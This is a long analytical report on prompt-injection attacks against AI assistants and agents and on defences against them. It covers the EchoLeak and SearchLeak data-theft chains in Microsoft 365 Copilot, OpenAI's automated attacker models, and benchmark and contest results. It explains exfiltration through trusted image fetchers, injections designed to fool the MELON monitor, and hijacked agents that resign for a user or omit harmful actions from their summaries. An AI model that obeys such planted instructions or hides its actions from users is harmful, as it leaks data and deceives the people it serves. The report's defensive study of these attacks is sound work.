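| Shorten the list of trusted addresses and control what trusted services will fetch | Microsoft |
| Answer from internal sources unless the user asks for outside mail | Microsoft must build it, and could let customers choose |
| Ask the user before contacting an outside site | Microsoft must build it, and the user decides |
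| Limit which files the assistant can read | Customer, through employees' access rights |
| Set rules for confidential material and train staff | Customer |
| Log prompts, sources and outgoing requests | Microsoft must record them, and the customer must examine them |

Only Microsoft can repair the four safeguards that failed. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting or change in employees' behaviour that could have prevented the attack. Customers can control little beyond how much Copilot can read.

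Marking outside text is a weaker repair than keeping outside mail out of answers about internal matters. Marking depends on the model respecting the marks, which the findings of Ye and colleagues make doubtful, whereas software can keep outside mail out before the model reads anything. Reddy and Gujral say EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule, which resembles the rule on privileges that David C quoted. However, Copilot could then no longer combine a client's letter with the firm's own notes on that client, which is much of what an accountant would want from it. Microsoft has reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts.

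Reddy and Gujral also chart which repairs should stop which steps of the attack. They once attribute these results to "our tests", but acknowledge elsewhere that they ran no experiments and did not reproduce EchoLeak, so the chart is a reasoned prediction. SearchLeak soon provided a case to compare it with.

### SearchLeak

On 15 June 2026, the data-security company Varonis described a second chain in *SearchLeak*. It uses the enterprise search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, where employees can ask questions about the company's mail and files. A link to this page can contain a question, so that the search starts when the page opens. Varonis found that Copilot treated the text in the link as instructions as well as a search query. An attacker could send an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and one click would make Copilot search the employee's mail on the attacker's behalf.

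The instructions told Copilot to put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that made the browser treat Copilot's output as plain text, but it took effect only after Copilot had finished writing. By then, the browser had already requested the image, because it displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it.

Varonis still had to bypass the trusted-address list, and did so much as Aim Labs had. Bing was on the list, and its image search fetches any picture whose address a user supplies. The browser contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server at an address containing the stolen text.

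EchoLeak and SearchLeak both relied on automatic image loading and a trusted Microsoft service that fetched untrusted addresses. SearchLeak differed in using a new way in, exploiting a timing error, and requiring a click. The click is weak evidence that Copilot had become harder to attack, because Varonis started from a different feature and does not report trying an email-only attack.

The most damaging detail for Microsoft is that the trusted-address gap returned. Aim Labs had printed the list of trusted addresses in its EchoLeak post, and Bing was on it. The Teams service had already shown that data can escape through a trusted site that fetches other sites on request, so anyone could have checked the list for other services that did the same. Microsoft either did not check, missed Bing, or kept it for a reason it has not published. Reddy and Gujral's advice to trust only the vendor's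 own addresses would not have been enough, since Teams and Bing both belong to Microsoft. Varonis now recommends reviewing trusted lists for what each service does with the addresses it receives, which is the useful test.

SearchLeak also shows a limit of separating outside text from inside text. The attacker's instructions arrived in the place reserved for the employee's own question, rather than in an email or document that Copilot could mark as foreign, so a rule restricting Copilot's use of outside mail would not have stopped them. A simpler remedy would be to show the employee the question and wait for confirmation before running it.

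Varonis lists emails, calendar entries and company files among the data at risk, because Copilot can search whatever the employee can. The instructions Varonis published extracted only the subject line of one email, but even that can do harm, since some services put one-time login codes there. An attacker who obtained the code for an accountant's login to a tax portal might have a few minutes to use it.

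Microsoft published its record of SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis' account appeared. The record describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" and not exploited. Neither company says when Varonis reported it, so the time Microsoft took to fix it is unknown.

### Reprompt and the consumer version of Copilot

Varonis had used this kind of link before, in an attack it called Reprompt. It later identified the target as Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, so the attack does not count as another failed repair of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Taler (2026), in *Reprompt*, writes that the attack "bypasses enterprise security controls entirely", which could suggest that it affected the corporate product.

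Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Varonis was surprised to find the same technique working in enterprise search, where it expected stronger safeguards. Varonis does not say whether it first tried this before or after the January patch, so the technique may have outlasted that patch by months or hardly at all. Still, Microsoft already had a report of the weakness in one of its assistants, and Varonis researchers, rather than Microsoft, found it in the other.

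The published accounts show Microsoft closing one instance of a weakness after EchoLeak while another stayed open. They do not show SearchLeak defeating a specific repair that Microsoft made after EchoLeak. The Next Web overstates the pattern when it describes EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as three disclosures in six months, each of which got past the protections from the previous fix. EchoLeak and SearchLeak were disclosed a year apart, and Reprompt affected a different product.

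### What customers gain and lose when the vendor fixes everything

Microsoft hosts Copilot, so its fixes reached every customer without anyone installing anything. The accounting firm from the earlier example, which may have no security staff, would get the repair at the same time as a large bank. When customers have to install a patch themselves, attackers can study it and then attack companies that have not yet applied it. Because no Copilot customer was left unpatched, Aim Labs and Varonis could publish their methods in detail without giving criminals a working attack.

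In return, the customer has to trust the vendor's claim that the repair works. Copilot ran for some weeks in spring 2025 with an incomplete first fix, and customers could not tell that it was incomplete. Once researchers publish an attack, a capable customer can try it on its own accounts, but a failed attempt shows only that this particular attack no longer works. A customer would have needed to see the changes to learn whether Microsoft had dealt with the Teams service alone or with every service like it.

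Customers also didn't know about EchoLeak during the months Microsoft spent working on it. Secrecy before a fix is normal, because a warning to customers would reach attackers too. If Aim Labs is right that no setting would have helped, the secrecy harmed customers less than it might have. But a firm with especially sensitive files could have moved them out of Copilot's reach or stopped using Copilot for a while, a choice Microsoft in effect made for all its customers by not telling them.

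After the fix, customers need to know whether they were attacked before it. Aim Labs says its readers' organisations were very likely at risk until recently, but that Microsoft has confirmed no customers were affected. Both can be true, because a company can be vulnerable without being attacked. Microsoft does not explain in its public statement or CVE record how it checked.

Customers have slightly more evidence to look for here than in the ChatGPT thefts that ran entirely from OpenAI's servers. In both Copilot attacks, the employee's browser made the first request, to Teams or Bing, and the URL contained the attacker's address and the stolen data. A firm that records full URLs might find such a request in its logs. But many firms record only the site's name, because the rest of the URL is encrypted, and a visit to Teams or Bing looks like ordinary office work.

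### What a CVE for a hosted service tells a deployer

A CVE for a cloud flaw used to mean that customers or others in the industry needed to act. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the rules had allowed CVEs in such cases since 2019, and that Microsoft issued them on that basis. Cloud companies usually said nothing about flaws they could fix alone.

In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would start issuing CVEs for all critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers had to act. The CVE programme's revised rules encouraged this by recommending an identifier for any flaw that could cause significant harm. Microsoft marks these records with a tag for exclusively hosted services and lets customers filter them out. Because the commitment covers only critical flaws, deployers cannot use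 the number of Copilot CVEs to count the security holes Microsoft has closed.

The records contain little detail. The EchoLeak entry in the public database GCVE (2025) describes the flaw in one sentence, as AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It has a dash where a record for installed software would list the affected versions. It does not include when the flaw arose, when Microsoft closed it or how a customer could look for signs of an attack. Microsoft gave the SearchLeak record the same title as EchoLeak's, and used it again for another Copilot flaw in 2026 that also required no customer action.

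Microsoft's severity score fell from 9.3 for EchoLeak to 6.5 for SearchLeak, but deployers should not read this as progress, because most of the drop reflects a change in how Microsoft judged two rather similar thefts. For EchoLeak, Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data. The score of 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database included neither judgement. Microsoft's score for SearchLeak also left out both, although Microsoft still rated the flaw critical on its own scale. The only difference between the database's assessment of EchoLeak and Microsoft's assessment of SearchLeak is that SearchLeak needed a click.

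Other figures in these records make sense only for installed software. In November 2026, GCVE still showed EchoLeak with an exploit-prediction score of about 7%, higher than the scores of 94% of known flaws. Companies use such scores to decide which machines to patch first. A company that did so would put EchoLeak near the top of its list, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw about seventeen months earlier.

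The deployer still has to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw before it was fixed. Security Point Break (2026), commenting on eight other Microsoft cloud flaws that needed no customer action, wrote: "Microsoft patched the problem. You own the exposure." That is a commentator's slogan, and a firm can do little about an exposure it cannot examine. The SearchLeak record, published on 4 June, showed that a critical flaw had existed in Copilot but included nothing the accounting firm could search for. Varonis' account on 15 June identified the signs to look for, which were suspicious search links and requests to Bing's image search. If the firm kept its web logs for thirty days, it could then look back only to the middle of May. Without the date of the fix, it could not tell whether those logs covered any of the time when the attack still worked.

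## OpenAI's Atlas browser: finding attacks first and retraining the agent

Outside researchers found nearly all the flaws described so far. A vendor that found attacks first could fix them before outsiders used them, and OpenAI tries to do this for its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In Atlas's agent mode, ChatGPT views web pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, so it can act on any site where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) explains how the company searches for prompt injections that work against this agent and retrains it on the results.

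### From simulated attack to retrained agent

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. An attempt succeeded if the browser agent carried out a harmful task, such as sending an email or moving money, which could take dozens of steps.

Before committing to an injection, the attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection during a task. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses this record to revise the draft and test it again, repeating the process several times. The record helps much more than a plain "failed" would, because it shows the step at which the agent went back to the user's request.

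In OpenAI's example, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. After OpenAI's update, the agent catches this injection and asks the user how to proceed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

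OpenAI then retrains the browser agent on the successful attacks, prioritizing those that still work against it. The attack records also reveal weaknesses outside the model, which OpenAI can address by changing its monitoring, the model's safety instructions or other safeguards. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate it in the same loop. OpenAI had given all Atlas users a retrained model by the time it published its account.

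OpenAI claims three advantages over outside attackers: access to its models' internals, knowledge of its own defences, and computing power. The first matters most in the simulations, because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so an outsider whose attack fails has to guess why. OpenAI also expects its own attacker to improve as its models do, although outsiders can use better models too.

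Together, these points make a good case that a vendor can stay ahead of attackers. Finding injections is largely a matter of search, and OpenAI can search faster than attackers, with better feedback, before it releases a model. It also doesn't have to find every wording if an agent trained to resist one attack also resists similar ones.

### What OpenAI did not measure

The December post omits success rates from before and after retraining, the number of attacks the loop found, how long each took to fix and whether the retrained agent became worse at ordinary tasks. OpenAI does say that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in its own human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its maker can fix it. This is evidence that the attacker finds things people miss. Judging whether OpenAI is ahead would also require knowing how many of the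 attacks that outsiders report later had already been found by OpenAI.

OpenAI does not expect the loop to eliminate prompt injection. It writes that the problem, like scams and social engineering on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Less than two months later, it announced Lockdown Mode, which limits the damage an attack can do without relying on the model to resist it.

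The Decoder objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams. It argues that scams exploit human inattention, trust and haste, and companies can train people to be more careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models that OpenAI is responsible for fixing. In its view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

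The objection is right about who can make the repair. OpenAI advises users to stay logged out where they can, check confirmation requests and avoid broad instructions. These precautions may reduce the harm, but they don't change the model. However, OpenAI uses the comparison mainly to predict that attackers will keep adapting, and they probably will, no matter whose weakness they exploit. The comparison also misleads deployers, because a scam that fools one employee may not fool the next, while every customer's agent runs on a copy of the same model. An injection that works on one agent therefore has a good chance of working on the others.

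### GPT-Red

Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) supplied some of the missing numbers. GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI trained alongside a group of defender models. OpenAI rewarded the defenders for resisting attacks and completing their own tasks. As they improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and has used it or its precursors in training every main model since GPT-5.3.

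OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in its own copy of a published contest, using scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and the humans succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order new stock worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This suggests that attacks developed in a simulator can work on a live product.

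The results also show that retraining can make a known type of attack much less effective. An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks. These succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model of July 2026. Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

In a direct injection, the user tries to override the instructions of the company that built the system. The accounting firm worries about indirect injections, which arrive in other people's emails and documents. GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in handling injections hidden in images (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its training material probably has the same gaps.

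### The developers' own figures

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table shows indirect injection results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the predecessor of Opus 5.5. A dash marks details missing from the accounts cited here.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate | Earlier model |
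|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | – | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | – | 2.0% | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | – | Off | 3.7% | 31.5% (Opus 4.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | – | On | 0% | 0.5% (Opus 4.8) |

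The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the first as a rise in successful defences from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, cover coding, tool use and computer control. OpenAI had safeguards on for Astra in that test but does not say whether they were on for GPT-5.6 Sol, so retraining may not account for the whole improvement.

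Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Gray Swan results in Anthropic's card, and the news aggregator TechFeed describes the test. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not comparable. When both companies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The attack sets differ in size, and the companies may also have run the model differently.

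Anthropic's results cast doubt on how well training against GPT-Red protects a model from other attackers. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break GPT-5.5, and that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, became highly resistant after training on GPT-Red's attacks. But in Anthropic's results, Gray Swan's attacks had nearly the same success rate against both models within fifteen attempts, at 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't clearly contradict OpenAI's account, since Anthropic is a competitor and OpenAI's most striking figure was for direct injections. Still, a model can become very good at resisting its developer's attacker without becoming noticeably better at resisting others. Astra's improvement from 27.0% to 8.5% is more persuasive than its near-perfect internal score because Gray Swan supplied the attacks.

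Gray Swan also publishes its own results. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (December 2026) puts the chance that at least one of fifteen attacks succeeds at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Claude models did nearly as well as Gemini. A deployer's choice of model evidently makes a large difference.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, but only with Auto Mode, a pair of safeguards that scan incoming text for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode, Opus 5 did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 5, against which attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no failures about one time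 in twenty (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

The Opus 4.8 browser figures, which VentureBeat reported in May 2026, are shares of attempts in a test that also had 129 scenarios. The 3.7% for Opus 5 appears to be a share of attempts too, since no whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives that percentage. If Anthropic kept the same attacks, the model itself improved more than eightfold in about two months.

In older figures, attack success depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would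 have reached 78.6% within eight attempts. Attacks must therefore have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and rarely in others, and a deployer cannot tell from the average which kind its own work resembles.

A model's attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder wrote in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 fell for targeted attacks more than three times out of ten, which it called unacceptable for agents that handle transactions. That figure gave the attacker ten tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 4.7% for one try, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Those results came from an earlier Gray Swan test, so they do not show how much Opus 5 has improved. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it wrote in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* that prompt injection was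 "far from a solved problem."

### When more attacks make a weaker defence

OpenAI's loop depends on collecting attacks that are good training material. He, Wang and colleagues from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found in *PIPETTE* (2026) that a larger collection is not necessarily better. They compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model.

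Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers used each tool's successful attacks to retrain a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, again with reinforcement learning, then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. Two of these were adaptive attacks that could rewrite the injection about 250 times for each task.

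Against whichever of the three attacks worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's instructions in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a simpler training method that teaches the model to imitate correct behaviour. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

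Only the first gap is large, though. On Llama, the difference was one task with reinforcement learning and two with the simpler method. On Qwen3-4B with the simpler method, PISmith's collection gave the better defence by one task. These results are good evidence that extra attacks do not reliably improve the defence, but much weaker evidence that they weaken it.

The researchers think this happens because the attack tools get stuck. A tool is rewarded whenever an attack works, so once it finds a successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can keep earning rewards without finding another. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool satisfied its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent that trains on thousands of rewordings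 of one trick may learn to resist only that trick. In an earlier account of its own work, OpenAI also wrote that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced each tool's descriptions to a list of basic strategies and scored from 0 to 1 how well that list explained attacks from an unseen method. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The tools kept finding successful attacks, but few of these used new strategies.

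### The remedy and its remaining failures

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, adds a reward for new strategies. The extra reward is *s*(1 − *E*), where *s* is 1 if an attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is a score for how fully the known strategies explain the attack. A reworded version of an old attack earns almost no extra reward, and a new attack that fails earns none. PIPETTE regularly updates its list of known strategies, so a new strategy soon stops earning the reward.

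This produced 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than PISmith had found. Retraining on them with the same reinforcement learning method reduced the worst result to 8 of 40 tasks. The largest collection gave the strongest defence, which fits the view that PISmith's attacks were too repetitive rather than too few.

PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns. Ordinary retraining can make an agent give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished. Llama completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks before retraining, and between 15.46% and 29.90% after retraining on the two older tools' collections. PIPETTE trains the agent to check whether new material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also rewards individual words in the agent's output that fit the user's task better than the attacker's.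 After this training, Llama completed 41.24% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B's completion rate rose from 61.86% to 64.95%.

The hardest test of the full system used adaptive attacks against three models on the same 40 tasks. The most successful attack hijacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in 4 tasks, down from 37 before the training. On the other two models, it succeeded in 2 tasks and 1 task. The hardened agents were therefore much harder to hijack, but persistent attackers could still do it.

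Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore describe known weak spots and would probably be lower in ordinary use. In other respects the test favoured the defence, because the attacker was a model as small as Qwen3-4B, had no instructions designed to defeat PIPETTE, and stopped after about 250 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might do better. They also have not checked their strategy score against human judgement, and they do not claim that repetition explains the whole gap between the two older tools.

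These results may not apply to OpenAI. The models in the study have 4 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. OpenAI also trains GPT-Red against defenders that keep improving, which should discourage it from repeating attacks, whereas He and colleagues ran their attacker against a fixed model and retrained the agent once. But OpenAI has not published a measure of how varied GPT-Red's attacks are. GPT-5.6 Sol's flat result on Gray Swan's test is consistent with the attacks being too similar, but it could have other causes. Help Net Security suggests that customers ask vendors how many distinct techniques they tested, how well the agent withstood hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

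### What a new variant costs an attacker

Retraining can make attacks take more effort. Schneier on Security reports that on Gray Swan's test, the chance that a single attempt succeeds fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 500 on average for one success, up from 200. Gray Swan had selected strong attacks, so a less skilled attacker would probably need more. The leading vendors are making progress in ensuring that each new variant takes more effort than the last.

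The increase applies mainly to finding a variant that works. Reusing it takes very little effort until the vendor discovers it and retrains the model or adds a block. Failed attempts also take little effort when they are automated, and the attackers in the PIPETTE study needed only a small, freely available model to try hundreds of versions. OpenAI's greater access and computing power make it more likely to find a given variant first, but it has to keep searching for as long as outsiders do.

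An attacker also doesn't have to make all 500 attempts on one company. If he doesn't mind whose data he steals, he can send one email to each of 500 accounting firms and expect about one success, at the rate in Gray Swan's test. Each of the other firms would have at most one failed attempt in its logs and little reason to investigate it. Only the vendor, whose systems process all 500 emails, could see that they are connected.

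## Published defences tested against attackers who adapt

An attack success rate depends on who chose the attacks. The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of attacks, often one that other researchers published before the defence existed, and count how many get through. A developer can adjust a defence until it stops nearly everything on the list. When the listed attacks stop working, attackers will write new ones.

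*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much adapting an attack can change the result. The stock injection in AgentDojo, a published set of simulated office tasks, never worked on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added. The researchers then ran a search that rewrote the injection after each failure, and it found one that worked in 75% of the scenarios. A developer who tested a useless filter on GPT-5 Mini with only the stock injection could have truthfully reported that no attack succeeded.

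Attackers do even better if they know how a defence works. MELON, one of the defences in the study, runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a neutral request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the instruction as coming from the tool results rather than the user. The search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios on the open model Llama-3.3-70B without any information about MELON's design. When the researchers gave the attacker the design, it wrote injections that told the agent to behave normally if it was only summarising, and the rate rose to 95%. Giving the attacker this information is reasonable because MELON's design is in a published paper, and security researchers have long assumed that attackers know the system they are attacking.

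### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences of four types: special prompts, retraining, filters, and checks that rely on a secret. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. In every attack, the attacker proposes some inputs, scores what the system does with them, and uses the most promising ones to write the next batch. One method was a search in which a language model rewrote the inputs, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The researchers also trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, used a target model's internals to calculate changes to the inputs, and recruited human attackers.

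RPO, which uses a special prompt, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, both defend against jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. These results matter little to an accounting firm worried about emails from strangers.

The other ten defences are meant to stop prompt injection, though the tests of StruQ and Data Sentinel involved no agent with tools. StruQ retrains a model to ignore commands in documents, and the attacker made the retrained model print a chosen phrase in every case. Data Sentinel checks whether a document distracts a second model from repeating a secret key. The attacker got past this check every time and also made the main model do a different task.

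The remaining eight were tested against the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded and the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed. The defences all use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, which is a retrained version of Llama-3.3-70B.

| Defence | How it works | Stock injection | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
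|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model on attacks | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
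| MELON | Compares two runs | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Few firms would keep such an assistant, and a version tuned to raise fewer false alarms might stop fewer attacks.

Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defences made the models no more robust. Their results for GPT-5 Mini don't fully support this, since the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. Results vary a good deal between single runs of the search, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The stock injection never succeeded with or without Spotlighting, so it could not have revealed the gap.

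The study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that took, so it set no limit on attackers' computing power. Its results therefore bear mainly on the closure test, which all twelve defences failed. It also reports the number of tries, which gives some indication of effort. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median was 13 tries against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, between 14 and 46 with one of the seven add-on defences, and 58 against GPT-5 Mini with no defence. By this measure, a deployer in 2025 would have gained more by switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 Mini than by adding any of these defences.

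These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates should not be applied to their successors. The explanation for MetaSecAlign's failure may also apply to later models. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of attacks also failed in image recognition, where the training that worked kept generating new attacks as the model learned. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red is an attempt to do this for language models.

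### Human attackers

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They did not tell participants whether a defence was running, but report that at least one participant beat each challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both participants and the search attempted, participants collectively succeeded in all and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran once. The best individual among those who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

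Success per attempt was much lower. In one challenge, 11.1% of attempts worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, but only 0.4% worked once MELON was added. Someone still got past MELON, but an attacker who didn't know its design had to work far harder. With some other defences, attacks succeeded more often than without them. The rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting, probably more because of who took part in each challenge than because of the defence.

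A larger contest in 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models but did not compare defences. Gray Swan, the organiser, reports success rates between 1.47% and 6.49%, depending on the model.

The next large contest dealt only with indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave it out of its final answer. In one scenario, an assistant sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and omits it from the summary. Because the 2025 contest set a different task, comparing the success rates does not show whether models had improved.

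Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also among the more robust. Some caution is warranted because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped with the contest or the paper, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

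Google's result seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's (2025) description of Gemini 2.5 as its most secure model family, which it credited partly to automated attacks by its own team. Both can be true, because Google was comparing Gemini 2.5 with earlier Gemini models, while a customer choosing between vendors needed a comparison with other vendors' models.

Even when few attempts succeed, attackers can still find a working attack in many scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate against every model, and participants did not run out of ideas. The models stayed the same throughout, so the contest could not show what happens when a vendor responds.

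Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, which gives the best evidence here on whether attacks that work on one model work on others. Only 44 attacks had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but they worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. One template, based on the claim that the agent was in a simulation, accounted for 63 near-identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. Attackers can therefore widely reuse an attack that works on the strongest model, but practising on a weak model does not help them much against a strong one.

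### Agent swarms

By autumn 2026, attacks that had worked a year earlier were becoming less effective. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that RL-Hammer and PISmith, the two attack tools used for comparison in the PIPETTE study, found no successful attacks on leading models and so had nothing to learn from. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL-Hammer had succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025. It adds that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from Gray Swan's contest work against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

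That is progress, but even a cleverly written saved attack is a fixed test. To find out what such tests miss, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker from sixteen AI agents in eight teams. Each agent proposes injections and sees how they score. The agents share notes and can see one another's best results. Each may test 20 injections, so together they have at most 320 tries per scenario.

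The researchers wrote 100 new scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to take a usually harmless action unrelated to the user's request. For example, a user might ask the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker uses an injection to try to make it also record blood pressure readings. An attack counts as successful only if the agent uses the right tool with essentially the right details. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon running the swarm.

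| Target model | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
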